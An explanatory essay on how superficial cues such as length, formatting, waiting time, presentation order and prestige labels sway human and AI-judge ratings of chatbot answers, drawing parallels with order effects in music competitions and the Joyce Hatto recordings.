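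Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54 percent of the time. Arena suggests that some users had asked for insults, with prompts such as "Roast me". In those cases, treating the harsh tone as a superficial cue would be a mistake, because the user requested it. LMArena planned to add this sentiment control to all categories of the leaderboard, but it does not appear in Arena's changelog between July 2025 and October 2026.

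### Longer and slower answers in SEAL Showdown

Votes from another site show the same preference for length. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, runs a chat application in which users talk to a model of their choice. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes how the company builds a leaderboard from these chats. The application occasionally shows the user two answers, one from the current model and one from another, with both names hidden. The user can choose the left answer, the right answer, "both good" or "both bad".

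An answer won 67 percent of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer, and 20 percent of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. If the side of the screen an answer appears on makes no difference, the remaining 13 percent of comparisons were ties, and the longer answer won 77 percent of the comparisons that weren't ties. This gap in length is very large, though. In English, 2,000 tokens is roughly 1,500 words, while the median answer in the data that Chen and colleagues used had 57.

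These percentages are correlations, and they mix the effect of length with differences between models, since a model that writes longer answers may also be better. Scale AI therefore ran its own version of style control, with terms for length, formatting and loading time. People still tended to prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers after this adjustment. Correcting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth, because both often wrote long answers.

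OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did not consistently add formatting codes for headings and bold type when Scale AI accessed them through their programming interface, so users saw plainer text from them than from most rivals. Both models ranked low, but correcting for formatting alone raised o3 from ninth to fifth, while o4-mini stayed twelfth. A developer who treated the uncorrected ranking as a measure of reasoning ability would have underrated o3, partly because of its plain formatting.

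Slower answers were also more likely to win. Both answers appear on the screen as the models write them, so users can see which one finishes first. Scale AI guesses that people unconsciously take the wait as a sign that the model is "thinking" more deeply, not that they enjoy waiting. If so, waiting time is a superficial cue that isn't in the text of the answer.

But a model may also take longer on a particular question because it works through more steps, and its answer may be better as a result. The model's score reflects its average strength, so it cannot account for an unusually good answer to one question. Scale AI's comparison of Claude models with and without extended thinking gives this explanation some support. The slower, thinking versions did better on difficult questions but had little advantage on easier ones. If users were mainly impressed by the wait, the thinking versions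 should have gained on easy questions too. An experiment could show whether the wait itself affects ratings by delaying identical answers by random amounts.

### What people say they want and what they reward

Participants in PRISM, the public dataset that Chen and colleagues used, stated their priorities before they rated up to four answers to each of their own prompts. Researchers can therefore compare the ratings with what participants said they valued, which they could not tell from votes alone.

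Chen and colleagues devised a computable text measure for each of seven qualities in the survey. They added five features that the survey had not asked about: length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, phrases that praise or validate the user, and refusal language. The model that wrote an answer and the answer's position on the screen together explained 19.5 percent of the variation in ratings among answers to the same prompt. Adding the seven text measures raised this to 22.6 percent. Adding the five other features instead raised it to 23.1 percent, and adding all twelve raised it to 25.6 percent.

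The features participants were not asked about therefore predicted ratings at least as well as the text measures did. This does not prove that people misjudge their own priorities, because some of the text measures were crude. The measure for "factual and informative" counted numbers and capitalized words and was almost unrelated to how factual participants found an answer, so someone who cared about facts would not necessarily prefer answers that scored high on it.

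Chen and colleagues found a closer match when they measured each of the 21 models by how factual, creative or helpful other participants had found its answers. People who said they cared more about one quality than the others gave higher ratings to models that other participants had judged strong on that quality, even though they never saw those judgments. The link disappeared when the researchers deliberately paired each priority with the wrong quality, so it reflected more than a general liking for good models.

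Stated priorities therefore contain real information, but little about length. The comments participants wrote after their conversations were more useful. About 7 percent asked for shorter answers at least once, and 24 percent asked for longer ones. Those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when the requests came from earlier conversations. People seem able to report a preference about length when they have a specific answer in front of them, so a survey could ask them about it then.

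The preference for length also varied from person to person. On a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spreads their ratings, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9 percent of people would rate longer answers lower, other things being equal, and the rest would share the bias toward length to some degree.

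Some of PRISM's later comparisons were between two answers from the same model to the same prompt, so longer answers could not have won there only because better models wrote them. An increase of one standard deviation in length was still associated with 1.84 extra points on the 100-point scale, compared with 5.56 for the first answers in a conversation. However, an answer can be longer because it contains more of what the person needed, even when both come from the same model.

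### Preference and accuracy

A preference for longer answers misleads raters only if those answers are not better, and ratings alone cannot show whether they are. In July 2026, Arena introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with fact-checking. An automated system extracts the checkable claims from both answers, and AI search agents estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The answer with the higher average estimate wins the factual comparison. Factuality counts for 25 percent of the combined ranking and human votes for the rest.

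Arena checked more than 2 million claims and found only a weak positive relationship between a model's popularity with voters and its factuality. One reason is that a long answer full of facts can look comprehensive and win the vote while introducing more errors. Another is that a model can avoid false claims by refusing to give any information, which makes its answers useless. Votes are therefore a poor substitute for checking facts, but the weak relationship doesn't show that voters were wrong.

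Arena also argues that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", because people need answers they can read. A numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow, so a voter who prefers it has noticed a real advantage. But the same formatting can make a wrong answer look reliable. Checking the answer's claims addresses this problem more directly than subtracting points for lists, which penalizes good and bad formatting alike.

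Results from AI judges are more encouraging. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) had between 10 and 27 models answer each of five sets of questions with known answers. They then showed pairs of answers to an LLM judge, a language model used in place of a human rater, and asked it to choose the one it was more confident was correct, without giving it the correct answer. They turned these choices into a Bradley-Terry ranking of the models and compared it with the ranking by accuracy.

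On four of the five sets, the two rankings ordered only 6 to 9 percent of model pairs differently. On the fifth, SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, they ordered about 20 percent differently. The judge itself answered only 4.9 percent of those questions correctly. When Remeli and Hardt had the same judge mark each answer right or wrong instead of comparing two, the share of pairs ordered differently rose to 38 percent.

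In about 58 percent of all the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness could not decide between them. A ranking based only on these comparisons still put 84 percent of model pairs in the correct order. This happened because the more accurate models also tended to write answers that the judge preferred when accuracy was equal, so appearance was partly a signal of quality in this setting.

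Correcting for length and formatting hardly changed Remeli and Hardt's rankings, unlike those on Chatbot Arena in 2024. The tasks may explain the difference. Remeli and Hardt's questions had correct answers, which the judges were told to look for, whereas Arena's voters ask whatever they like and choose the answer they prefer. The judges were also language models, so the result does not show that human raters can ignore style. Remeli and Hardt also did not test models trained specifically to win such comparisons.

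### Changing one cue at a time

A more direct test changes one cue and keeps the rest of the answer the same, much as Behne kept the sound of a piano recording but changed the pianist in the picture. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) uses speech as the material and language models that can process audio as the judges. The researchers call a cue an acoustic shortcut if it is irrelevant to quality but changes a judge's verdict on quality, or if the judge gives it much more weight than human listeners do.

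The judges first received two copies of the same speech clip, one 6 decibels louder, which roughly doubles the height of the sound wave. All five judges that compared clips in pairs favored the louder copy, choosing it 57.8 percent of the time on average, with ties counted as half. Fifteen human listeners also favored it, at 61.2 percent. The human figure comes from only twelve pairs of clips, but it suggests that people share this bias.

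In a second test, Huo and colleagues used text-to-speech systems to voice pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one concise and one more elaborate. The AI judges chose the elaborate version 70.7 percent of the time, while human listeners chose it 54.7 percent of the time, which is not clearly different from chance. When the researchers lengthened the concise clip with silence or by repeating it, the judges tended to prefer the original, so they were rewarding additional varied speech rather than duration. Padding could still work in text, because a padded written answer is closer to the elaborate sentence than to the added silence.

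When asked for their reasons, the judges relied on a few general terms and rarely mentioned the cue that the researchers had changed. People's explanations have a similar gap. In PRISM, the reasons participants gave for a choice closely matched the qualities they perceived in the answer but were only weakly related to measured features such as length. A developer who wants to know whether raters reward length therefore has to measure it rather than rely on their explanations.

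Remeli and Hardt ran a comparable experiment on written answers. Some models fail to stop after their final answer and repeat parts of it, which the researchers call echo. Answers with echo were also more likely to be wrong, so a judge with no other information has some reason to rate them lower. To test whether echo itself affected the verdict, Remeli and Hardt added three repetitions of the question and answer to one answer in each pair. This did not change whether that answer was correct.

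Without the echo, the judge chose answer A 65 percent of the time. It chose A 29 percent of the time when the echo was in A and 81 percent when it was in B, so moving text that contributed nothing changed the rate by 52 percentage points. In pairs where one answer was right and the other wrong, the difference was 7 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval running from a 21-point effect to a slight effect in the opposite direction. Remeli and Hardt conclude that the judge relies on correctness when it can, but the interval is wide enough that the echo could still have had some influence on these pairs.

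### How a small weight decides close calls

The Bradley-Terry formula itself predicts that a cue will matter less when one answer is clearly better. Suppose that some feature, such as tidy formatting, adds 0.4 to the difference in scores. The formula first converts the original chance of winning into a difference, using ln(p / (1 − p)), the logit scale. It then adds 0.4 and converts the result back:

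| Chance of winning without the cue | Difference in scores | Difference with the cue | Chance of winning with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.81 | 69% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.50 | 82% |
| 88% | 1.99 | 2.39 | 92% |
| 98% | 3.89 | 4.29 | 99% |

The cue adds ten wins in 100 evenly matched comparisons, but only about four in 100 where the answer would have won 88 percent of the time anyway. The cue has the same weight in both cases, but in the second there are fewer undecided votes for it to change. If the weaker answer has the cue instead, a stronger answer that people would choose 60 percent of the time for its content is chosen only half the time.

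The example of Anna and Ben, whose appearance decided the contest only when they sounded nearly alike, works on the same principle and suggests another reading of the echo experiment. In pairs where correctness didn't favor either answer, adding the echo to A lowered the difference in scores by about 1.5, and adding it to B raised the difference by about 0.8. If the judge gave the echo the same weight in every comparison and otherwise picked a right answer over a wrong one 95 percent of the time, moving the echo from one answer to the other would change its choices by about 13 percentage points on average. That is within Remeli and Hardt's confidence interval. The echo may have had no effect when the judge could identify the right answer, or its effect may have been too weak to overturn a clear verdict. The music experiments leave the same question open about jurors who see the performers.

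Before relying on raters to set style aside, developers would need to know whether raters stop giving weight to style when one answer is clearly better, or give it the same weight as always. If the weight stays constant, raters are still biased on these easy comparisons, but the bias is harder to see in their choices.

Scores at the top of a leaderboard are often close. A difference of 0.4 in Bradley-Terry scores equals about 69 points on the usual Elo scale, which many leaderboards use to display them. In Scale AI's ranking of September 2025, only 53 points separated the first model from the seventh, even after the correction for style. A remaining cue worth 0.4, present in every answer from the seventh model and none from the first, would have been enough to wrongly place the seventh model above the first.

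## How order of presentation affects music juries and AI raters

Musicians in a competition perform one after another, and raters often see two AI answers side by side. Order is easier to study than length or stage presence because organizers can assign it at random, so it is unrelated to talent.

### A lottery in Brussels

Twelve musicians reach the final of the Queen Elisabeth Competition. Two play each evening for six evenings, and each performs a concerto of their choice and a new work that nobody has heard. Ginsburgh (2003), in *Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts*, explains that the competition draws the playing order before the first round and keeps it through the final. The Strad describes the same six-evening format for the 2026 cello final.

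The draw creates a natural experiment. If the order made no difference, finalists in every slot would average about 6.5th place over many editions. If those in one slot place much worse than that, something about the slot must be responsible. The jurors may be judging that slot unfairly, or a pianist who opens the final may be more nervous and play worse. A gap between slots is therefore enough to show that the contest is unfair, but attributing the gap to the judging requires further evidence.

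The lottery covers everyone who enters, but the studies look only at finalists. If jurors were also hard on early players in the first rounds, the early players who reached the final would tend to be slightly better than the other finalists, which would hide part of the effect. Ginsburgh reports that tests on the data found no link between playing order and the musicians' quality.

Flôres and Ginsburgh (1996), in *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition*, found that finalists who played on the first day were less likely to rank near the top, while those on the fifth day were more likely to. The effect was much weaker for violinists than for pianists. Ginsburgh and Weyers (2013), in *Nominees, winners, and losers*, reprint the counts for the 132 finalists of eleven piano competitions between 1952 and 1991:

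| Final place | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st to 4th | 4 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 11 | 8 |
| 5th to 8th | 8 | 6 | 13 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| 9th to 12th | 10 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

With no order effect, each cell would hold about seven pianists. Half of those who played on day 5 finished in the top four, compared with 18 percent of those who played on day 1. But only 22 pianists played each day, and an ordinary chi-squared test, which ignores the order of the days, shows that luck alone would produce a table at least this uneven about 13 percent of the time. Comparing the first three days with the last three gives a clearer result (16 top-four places against 28, with a p-value of about 0.03), though such a split is easy to choose after seeing the numbers.

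In *Efficiency and Inefficiency in the Ranking in Competitions*, Glejser and Heyndels (2001) strengthened the case with a larger sample, all the piano and violin editions from 1956 to 1999. Their Dutch summary, *Naar wie moeten we dan luisteren?* (2001), gives the average final place, out of twelve, for each slot. Musicians who opened the final placed 8.75th on average, and those who closed the first evening placed 6.23rd. The best slot was the tenth, the second performance on the fifth evening, with an average of 4.73, about four places better than the opening slot.

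In Glejser and Heyndels's data, the second musician of an evening usually did better than the first, and the next evening's opener did worse again. Results also improved more gradually over the week. Both patterns remained statistically significant in analyses that accounted for other features of the finalists and their programs.

During this period, the competition stopped ranking all twelve finalists and began ranking only the top six. Accounts give different dates for the change, between 1992 and 1995. Glejser and Heyndels gave every unranked finalist a place of 9.5, the average of places seven to twelve. According to Ginsburgh and Weyers, jurors had to enter their marks each evening and could not revise them after hearing the remaining finalists. This rule may have contributed to the order effect.

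Glejser and Heyndels also found that women ranked lower in the piano competitions, that Soviet finalists ranked higher before 1990, and that pianists who played popular concertos ranked lower. These results are harder to interpret because no lottery assigned a pianist's sex, nationality or choice of concerto.

An order effect of this size shows that luck contributed to the ranking, but talent could still have contributed more. Ginsburgh and Weyers therefore go too far when they conclude that the finalists "seem to be randomly ranked". Glejser and Heyndels take the more defensible view that the ranking is distorted but still contains valuable information.

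### How a lucky slot can show what a ranking is worth

Highly ranked pianists go on to have better careers. The ranking itself may help their careers, or better pianists may earn both high ranks and good careers. Ginsburgh and van Ours (2003), in *Expert opinion and compensation*, used the lottery to separate these explanations, with a method called instrumental variables.

The method looks for something that shifts a pianist's rank without being related to talent. The playing order does this, so it can serve as the "instrument". The argument has four steps:

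1. Estimate how much an unlucky slot lowers a pianist's final rank.
2. Use the slot to predict each pianist's rank. Differences between these predictions reflect luck in the draw, not talent.
3. Check whether pianists with better predicted ranks had more successful careers.
4. If they did, conclude that the rank itself helped, since the predictions contain no information about who played better.

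With a single instrument, the calculation is one division:

effect of one place = difference in later success between slots / difference in rank between slots

Suppose pianists in the unlucky slot finish three places lower on average, and critics later rate them six points lower. Each lower place would then reduce a pianist's rating by two points. If their careers were equally good despite the lower finish, the ranking would have no effect on careers.

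The analysis used the 132 pianists from the eleven competitions. It had two instrumental variables based on order, one for whether a pianist opened the whole final and one for whether they opened an evening. Ginsburgh gives results for two measures of success, which are how many of three record catalogs listed the pianist and the total rating from twelve music critics, who each gave between 0 and 4 points.

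| Measure of success | Gain per place, simple comparison | Gain per place, using instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Record catalogs (0 to 3) | 0.092 | 0.188 |
| Critics' ratings (0 to 48) | 1.475 | 2.350 |

By the second method, finishing five places higher would add nearly 12 points to a pianist's rating from critics. Both results are statistically significant, so the study supports the claim that rankings affect careers. The size of the effect is much less certain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the critics' ratings is roughly 1.0 to 3.7 points per place.

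The increase in the estimates is odd. If talent were inflating the simple comparison, removing its influence should have made the estimated gain smaller. The difference may be due to chance, since the wide interval for the critics' ratings includes the simple estimate of 1.475. It may also come from the third instrument in the analysis, the pianist's sex, which is not assigned by lot and could affect a career in many ways other than through the ranking. In that case, the reasoning in step 4 would not hold.

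The method requires that a pianist's slot in the playing order affect their career only through their rank. The playing order could violate this requirement too, though less obviously. If nerves made the opening pianist play badly, a concert agent in the hall might have lost interest whatever the jury decided. No statistical test can fully establish that the requirement holds.

### Why playing late might help

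Researchers have proposed several reasons why later performers do better. The explanations overlap, but they make different predictions:

| Explanation | Who should benefit | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Judges avoid extreme marks early on | Good performers who go late and poor ones who go early | Move the same performance to a different position |
| Judges remember some performers better | The last performer, and perhaps the first | Have judges give marks immediately |
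| Judges compare each performer with earlier ones | In a strong field, those who come later | Leave out the first performer, who has no one to follow |
| Judges get used to a compulsory piece | Those who play it later | Look at contests without a shared piece |

*Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments* (Unkelbach and Memmert, 2014) gives the first explanation. A juror who gives the opening pianist 25 out of 25 has no higher mark left for someone better. Judges who want to be consistent therefore stay near the middle until they have a sense of the range. As a result, good performers who play early get lower marks than they otherwise would, and poor ones get higher marks.

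Unkelbach and Memmert describe several experiments that support this. In one, judges marked a single gymnastics routine as "bad", "average" or "good". Of those who expected to see eight routines, 25 percent chose "bad" or "good", compared with 57 percent of those who expected only one. They had all seen the same routine and nothing before it, so the difference must have come from how many routines they expected to see.

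In two other experiments, students and professors graded videos of oral exams. Good exams never received an A when they came first in a series of six, but 11.5 percent did when they came fifth. Poor exams failed 22.4 percent of the time in first position and 30.6 percent in fifth. Only 16 professors took part, so the evidence is weaker for experts than for students. If jurors also mark early performances cautiously, going first in a final with twelve excellent pianists is a disadvantage, because none of them is poor enough to benefit from a cautious mark.

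The explanation most specific to Brussels is the compulsory piece. According to the Queen Elisabeth Competition's *Imposed works*, nobody outside the competition hears this new work until the first evening of the final. Ginsburgh and van Ours suspected that jurors need time to get used to it and become less severe as the week goes on. Flôres and Ginsburgh recommended having someone play it for the jury once or twice beforehand, as quoted in Kimball Trombone's *Performance Order and Repertoire in Competitions*.

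Jurors' growing familiarity with the piece could explain the improvement over the week, but not the sawtooth pattern. They have heard the piece more often by the start of the second evening than at the end of the first, yet the performer who opened the second evening did worse than the one who closed the first. The violin final also has a new compulsory work, but playing order had a much weaker effect there.

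### What song contests add

Singers at the Eurovision Song Contest each perform a different song, so a shared compulsory piece can't explain an order effect there. *Expert Judgment Versus Public Opinion* (Haan, Dijkstra and Dijkstra, 2005) studied 758 entries in the 41 finals from 1957 to 1997, when juries chose the winner and the organizers drew the order by lot. In a field of 20, acts that sang late finished about 2.3 places higher than acts that sang near the beginning. The first act was an exception and did about as well as the last.

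That exception fits an explanation based on memory better than one based on cautious marking, since people often remember the first and last items in a series best. But Haan and colleagues point out that remembering a song well is no reason to like it more. The exception is also the reverse of the pattern in Brussels, where opening the final was the worst position.

Memory should matter less when judges give marks straight after each act. In *Save the last dance for me*, Bruine de Bruin (2005) compared Eurovision contests that used immediate marks with others in which juries waited until the end. Scores rose with later positions in both, and also in figure skating, where judges mark each skater immediately. Bruine de Bruin proposes that judges form their impressions one performer at a time even when they submit their marks later.

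At New Wave, an annual contest for young pop singers, 10 to 15 judges hold up their scores as soon as each singer finishes. In *Order effects in the results of song contests*, Antipov and Pokryshevskaya (2017) analyzed 576 performances from 2005 to 2016. Singing last instead of first improved a singer's ranking by about 19 percentage points, or nearly two places in a field of eleven. Order explained only 3.5 percent of the variation in rank, so its influence on most results was modest.

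Antipov and Pokryshevskaya then left out every singer who had performed first. The advantage of going late fell only slightly, from 19 to 16 points, so it wasn't just a penalty for singing first. The effect was also as strong on the second and third days as on the first. Judges who were cautious only until they knew the standard should have been less cautious by the second day, unless they started afresh each day.

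These tests do not rule out the comparison explanation. Antipov and Pokryshevskaya describe a version based on the work of the psychologist Amos Tversky. When a judge compares the current singer with an earlier one, features that only the current singer has count for more. In a strong field, most of these features are good, so each new singer has an advantage, but in a weak field they would mostly be faults, and singing later would be a disadvantage.

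A simpler order effect depends only on the previous performer. A strong act might make the next one look weaker by contrast, or it might raise the next score. The Conversation's *Our psychological biases mean order matters when we judge items in sequence* describes the second pattern as the usual one. If the order is random, strong and weak predecessors would even out over many contests, so this effect could harm or help individual musicians but would not produce a steady rise in scores.

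No single explanation accounts for all of these results. The effect appears even without a compulsory piece, and poor memory can't be the main cause where judges mark immediately. Cautious marking and comparison with earlier performers both remain plausible, and distinguishing them would require scores for weak performers as well as strong ones. Later singers can also watch their rivals and may try harder, so some of the effect may come from the performers rather than the judges.

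*Serial Position Bias Among Experts* (Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego, 2025) found that the judges of *The Great British Bake Off* favored the first dish they tasted in blind tests, so going late is not an advantage in every contest.

Expertise may reduce the effect of order, but the evidence conflicts. Haan and colleagues compared national finals decided by expert juries with finals decided by viewers' phone votes. In a final with eleven songs, going last instead of first raised a song's rank by about 2.5 places when the public voted and about 0.6 when experts did. The public's preference for late songs was no weaker when viewers had already heard the songs in a semi-final. However, countries chose their own voting systems, so the finals may have differed in other ways.

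From 2009 to 2012, Eurovision published separate jury and public rankings of the same songs, which allows a fairer comparison. The correlation between singing later and ranking higher was 0.14 for the juries and 0.21 for the public, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In 2013, Eurovision's producers began setting the running order themselves, which ended this natural experiment.

### First or second within a pair

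A person comparing two AI answers faces a much shorter sequence than a music jury does, and can usually look back at either answer because both stay on the screen. Memory should therefore matter less than it does for a jury. Order could still affect the comparison, because the rater has to read one answer first.

The account based on Tversky's work applies directly to pairs of answers. It predicts that when both are good, the one a person reads second has an advantage, because its particular strengths stand out against the first. When both are bad, the second has a disadvantage, because its particular faults stand out. These effects could nearly cancel out in an average across all pairs, so a developer who measured only that average could miss them.

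Screen side and reading order are separate influences on raters. English speakers will often read the left answer first. When they do, a preference for the left answer looks identical to a preference for the first one read. A developer could separate the two by revealing the answers one at a time and varying both the side and the order. In live chats such as Scale AI's, some users may start with whichever answer finishes generating first.

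LLM judges receive both answers in sequence as one text, and their verdict can change when the order is swapped. The judge in Remeli and Hardt's echo experiment favored answer A even without any echo. This could reflect a position effect, but the A answers may also have been better. Judging each pair again in the opposite order would separate the two possibilities.

### Drift over a rating session

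A rater may judge dozens of pairs in one sitting, and their standard may drift, as Lambert warned. Unkelbach and Memmert describe a related experiment with soccer referees, who watched ten fouls that each had about an even chance of deserving a yellow card. Referees who saw the fouls in the order of a match gave a card 36.4 percent of the time. Those who judged each foul separately, in random order, gave one 47.3 percent of the time.

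If AI raters are similarly cautious, the damage depends on what they have to record. Suppose that someone scores answers from 1 to 100 and becomes 5 points more generous by the end of a session. Answers that appear late then get 5 points they didn't earn. When the rater compares two answers side by side, the extra generosity applies to both and cancels out:

(quality of A + 5) − (quality of B + 5) = quality of A − quality of B

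This is an advantage of pairwise choices over scores, but only for changes that affect both answers equally. A tired rater may stop checking facts and rely more on length or formatting, which would favor one answer over the other. Early caution could also make raters reluctant to choose "A much better" in their first few comparisons, but this would have little effect on most developers, who discard the strength of a preference.

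A developer can give each rater the same tasks in a different random order, so that no model's answers appear mostly at the end of a session. Repeating some pairs would show whether a rater's choices change over time. A language model's choices can't drift over a session if it judges each pair in a fresh conversation, but they could drift if a developer puts many pairs into one prompt.

### What random order fixes

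A random draw gives every musician the same chance of a bad slot, but whoever gets it keeps the disadvantage, because no later performance makes up for it. An AI model on a public leaderboard is compared with other models thousands of times. If the site randomizes the order each time, the model appears first about as often as second, and the effects of order nearly cancel out.

Adding a position term to the Bradley-Terry formula shows how well this works:

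P(A beats B) = sigmoid(score A − score B + b), when A comes first

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(score A − score B − b), when A comes second

Here b is the advantage of coming first. Take the earlier example in which A's score is 0.8 higher, so that people choose it 69 percent of the time. Suppose that b is 0.4, a figure chosen for illustration. A then wins 77 percent of comparisons when it comes first and 60 percent when it comes second. Over 10,000 comparisons with a random order, the totals are:

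| | A first (5,000) | A second (5,000) | All 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices of A with no position effect | 3,450 | 3,450 | 6,900 |
| Choices of A with a position effect | 3,843 | 2,993 | 6,836 |

The overall win rate changes only slightly, from 69.0 to 68.4 percent. But A gained 393 choices when it came first and lost 457 when it came second, so position changed at least 850 individual verdicts. This mostly doesn't matter for deciding which model is better, but a reward model trained on the individual choices would have about 850 labels that depend on where an answer appeared.

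Those labels add noise, because the order is random and unrelated to the answers' content. They make the reward model harder to train but don't bias it toward any particular kind of answer. A fixed order would be far worse. If a company always showed its new model's answers first, the model would win 77 percent of the time instead of 69, and more data would only make the company more confident in the wrong figure.

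### What showing both orders adds

Antipov and Pokryshevskaya suggest reversing Eurovision's running order for the juries, who judge a dress rehearsal, so that their order effect would work against the public's. With AI answers, a developer can go further and have the same judge compare each pair both ways. In the example above, if the two verdicts are independent apart from the answers' quality and position, they combine as follows:

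| Result of the two comparisons | With no position effect | With a position effect of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| A wins both times | 48% | 46% |
| B wins both times | 10% | 9% |
| Whichever comes first wins both times | 21% | 31% |
| Whichever comes second wins both times | 21% | 14% |

The judge reverses its verdict in 45 percent of pairs with the position effect and would do so in 43 percent without it, so a high rate of reversals can come from ordinary inconsistency on close calls. The imbalance between the last two rows is a better sign of a position effect. It also gives the size of the effect, since half of ln(31/14) is about 0.4, the value of b in the example. If a language model always gives the same verdict for the same input, any reversal must come from the swap.

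Developers then have to decide what to do with pairs that received contradictory verdicts. Dropping them leaves cleaner labels but removes many close calls, so the judge looks more decisive than it is. Counting them as ties records that the judge had no stable preference.

Swapping also doubles the number of judgments. For a leaderboard, it may be better to spend that effort on new questions, with the answers in random order, because random order already averages out the effect of position and more questions test the models more broadly. Swapping is more useful when each label matters, as in a small test set. Human raters, however, may remember their first choice and repeat it. A developer can show the reversed pair to someone else instead, but then a different choice may only reflect different tastes.

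## How reputation and labels change ratings

Listeners often know who is playing before the music starts. A juror may remember a pianist from another competition, and a person chatting with an AI model usually knows which company made it. Such information is a prestige label if it changes how people rate the same thing. To measure its effect, researchers can play the same recording more than once and change only what they tell listeners.

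### The same recording under different names

In *But they told me it was professional*, Kroger and Margulis (2017) played pairs of piano performances to people without formal training in music. They told participants that one performance in each pair was by a conservatory student and the other by a world-renowned professional, but some pairs were the same recording played twice.

In the first experiment, participants guessed which performance was the professional's. They did better than chance, but they also tended to choose whichever they heard second. Chmiel and Schubert (2020) review this and similar experiments in *Imaginative Enrichment Produces Higher Preference for Unusual Music Than Historical Framing*, and report that participants gave higher ratings to the performance they had guessed was professional, even when the two recordings were identical. The guess may not have caused the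 higher rating, though, because someone who happened to enjoy the second playing more could have concluded that it was the professional's.

The second experiment avoided this problem because the researchers assigned the labels. Before each performance, they told participants, sometimes falsely, that a student or a professional was playing. Participants tended to prefer the performance labeled "professional", even when they heard the same recording twice. The real performer and the order of the two performances also affected their preferences.

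In *Overcoming Bias* (Aydogan, Flaig and colleagues, 2018), twenty listeners without musical training heard eight pairs of 70-second piano excerpts in a brain scanner. They heard each pair twice, with the "professional" and "student" labels swapped the second time. Their average enjoyment was 4.74 out of 7 for performances labeled "professional" and 4.48 for those labeled "student".

That is only about a quarter of a point, but it was statistically significant, while the difference between the real professionals and students was not. A sample of 20 could easily be too small to detect a small difference in playing, and Kroger and Margulis found one with more listeners.

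The scans showed more activity in a brain region linked to reward when listeners believed that a professional was playing, and this difference did not fade over the 70 seconds. By contrast, after 25 seconds the musicians in Waddell and Williamon's experiment had stopped penalizing a pianist for a poor stage entrance. The comparison is loose because brain activity and ratings are different measures, but listening longer does not necessarily weaken a first impression.

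The label may have changed how much the listeners enjoyed the performances as well as how they rated them. If so, they reported their enjoyment honestly, but their ratings would still mislead anyone who used them to compare the two pianists.

### How consistent the label effect is

Chmiel and Schubert found fourteen experiments, published between 1972 and 2018, that changed what listeners believed about the quality or status of music. In seven, listeners gave higher ratings when they had the more favorable information. Five had mixed results, and two found no benefit. In one of those two, adolescents who liked progressive pop heard a piece by the composer Toru Takemitsu. They rated it lower when the researchers said it came from a record by Roger Waters of Pink Floyd than when they heard it without any description.

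In the largest experiment, and one of the clearest, Duerksen (1972) played the same recording of a Beethoven sonata movement twice to 517 students, some of them music majors. Some were told that the first performance was by a world-famous pianist and the second by a graduate student, and others were told the reverse. The "famous" performance scored higher than the "student" one on all seven rating scales. It also scored higher than the same recording did with a control group that knew it was hearing one performance twice.

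Radocy (1976) found less consistent effects. In two experiments with 150 participants each, an authority figure hinted, moderately or strongly, that one excerpt was better than another. In the first experiment, some differences went against the hint. In the second, only 11 of 36 detailed comparisons were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about two, so the hints probably had some effect, but it was unreliable.

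Labels can also affect some listeners and not others. In an experiment with 170 people, listeners aged 40 or under liked a symphony movement more when the program note named Mozart as the composer instead of the little-known Josef Mysliveček. Older listeners showed no such preference.

Few of these participants were experts. Duerksen's music majors had some training, but their ratings followed the label just as other students' did. Silvey's 2009 study of high school band recordings included band directors, who are much closer to professional judges. The labels "concert band" and "wind ensemble" mattered for only two of six pairs of recordings. Concert band students preferred the recording when it was labeled as their own band's in one of those pairs, and as the wind ensemble's in the other. This gives little support to the idea that a prestigious label always helps.

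*The Repeated Recording Illusion* (Anglada-Tort and Müllensiefen, 2017) also found no clear effect of training. The researchers played 72 university students the same recording three times and claimed that each was a different performance. They did this with the end of a Bruckner symphony and with "Jailhouse Rock". For 60 of the students, a short text before each playing described a conductor or Elvis impersonator of low, medium or high prestige.

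Three-quarters of the students believed they had heard different performances, and those with six to eight years of musical training were no less likely to believe it. Students who believed it liked the music more with the high-prestige text, but their liking did not differ between the medium- and low-prestige texts. In 1977, a German radio station had similarly presented identical recordings under the names of three famous conductors. Of the 536 listeners who phoned in, 82 percent described differences between the recordings, though people who heard no difference may have been less likely to call.

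The illusion may partly reflect trust in the researcher. A student who suspects two recordings are identical may search for small differences because the experimenter has said they exist. Jurors know the performances they compare are different, so this part of the effect doesn't apply to them.

### The Joyce Hatto recordings

Experienced critics have also praised performances credited to the wrong musician. Joyce Hatto was an English pianist who stopped giving concerts in the 1970s. In the early 2000s, a small label run by her husband, William Barrington-Coupe, released more than 100 CDs under her name. They covered an enormous repertoire, and several critics thought them superb. Richard Dyer of *The Boston Globe* ranked her among the greatest living pianists, though hardly anyone had heard of her.

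In February 2007, months after Hatto's death, a listener put one of her Liszt CDs into a computer, and the music software identified it as a recording by another pianist, László Simon. At the request of *Gramophone* magazine, an audio engineer compared the sound files and found that they matched. Analysts soon traced other "Hatto" discs to other pianists, and Barrington-Coupe admitted that he had passed off their recordings as his wife's.

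The critics were wrong about who was playing, but their good reviews may have been deserved, since the recordings were by accomplished pianists. Showing that Hatto's name raised the ratings would require comparing reviews of the same recordings under both names, by critics who had no other reason to differ. The case does show that expert listeners did not notice that many different pianists had made these discs. Anglada-Tort and Müllensiefen's students made the opposite mistake when they heard one recording as three different performers.

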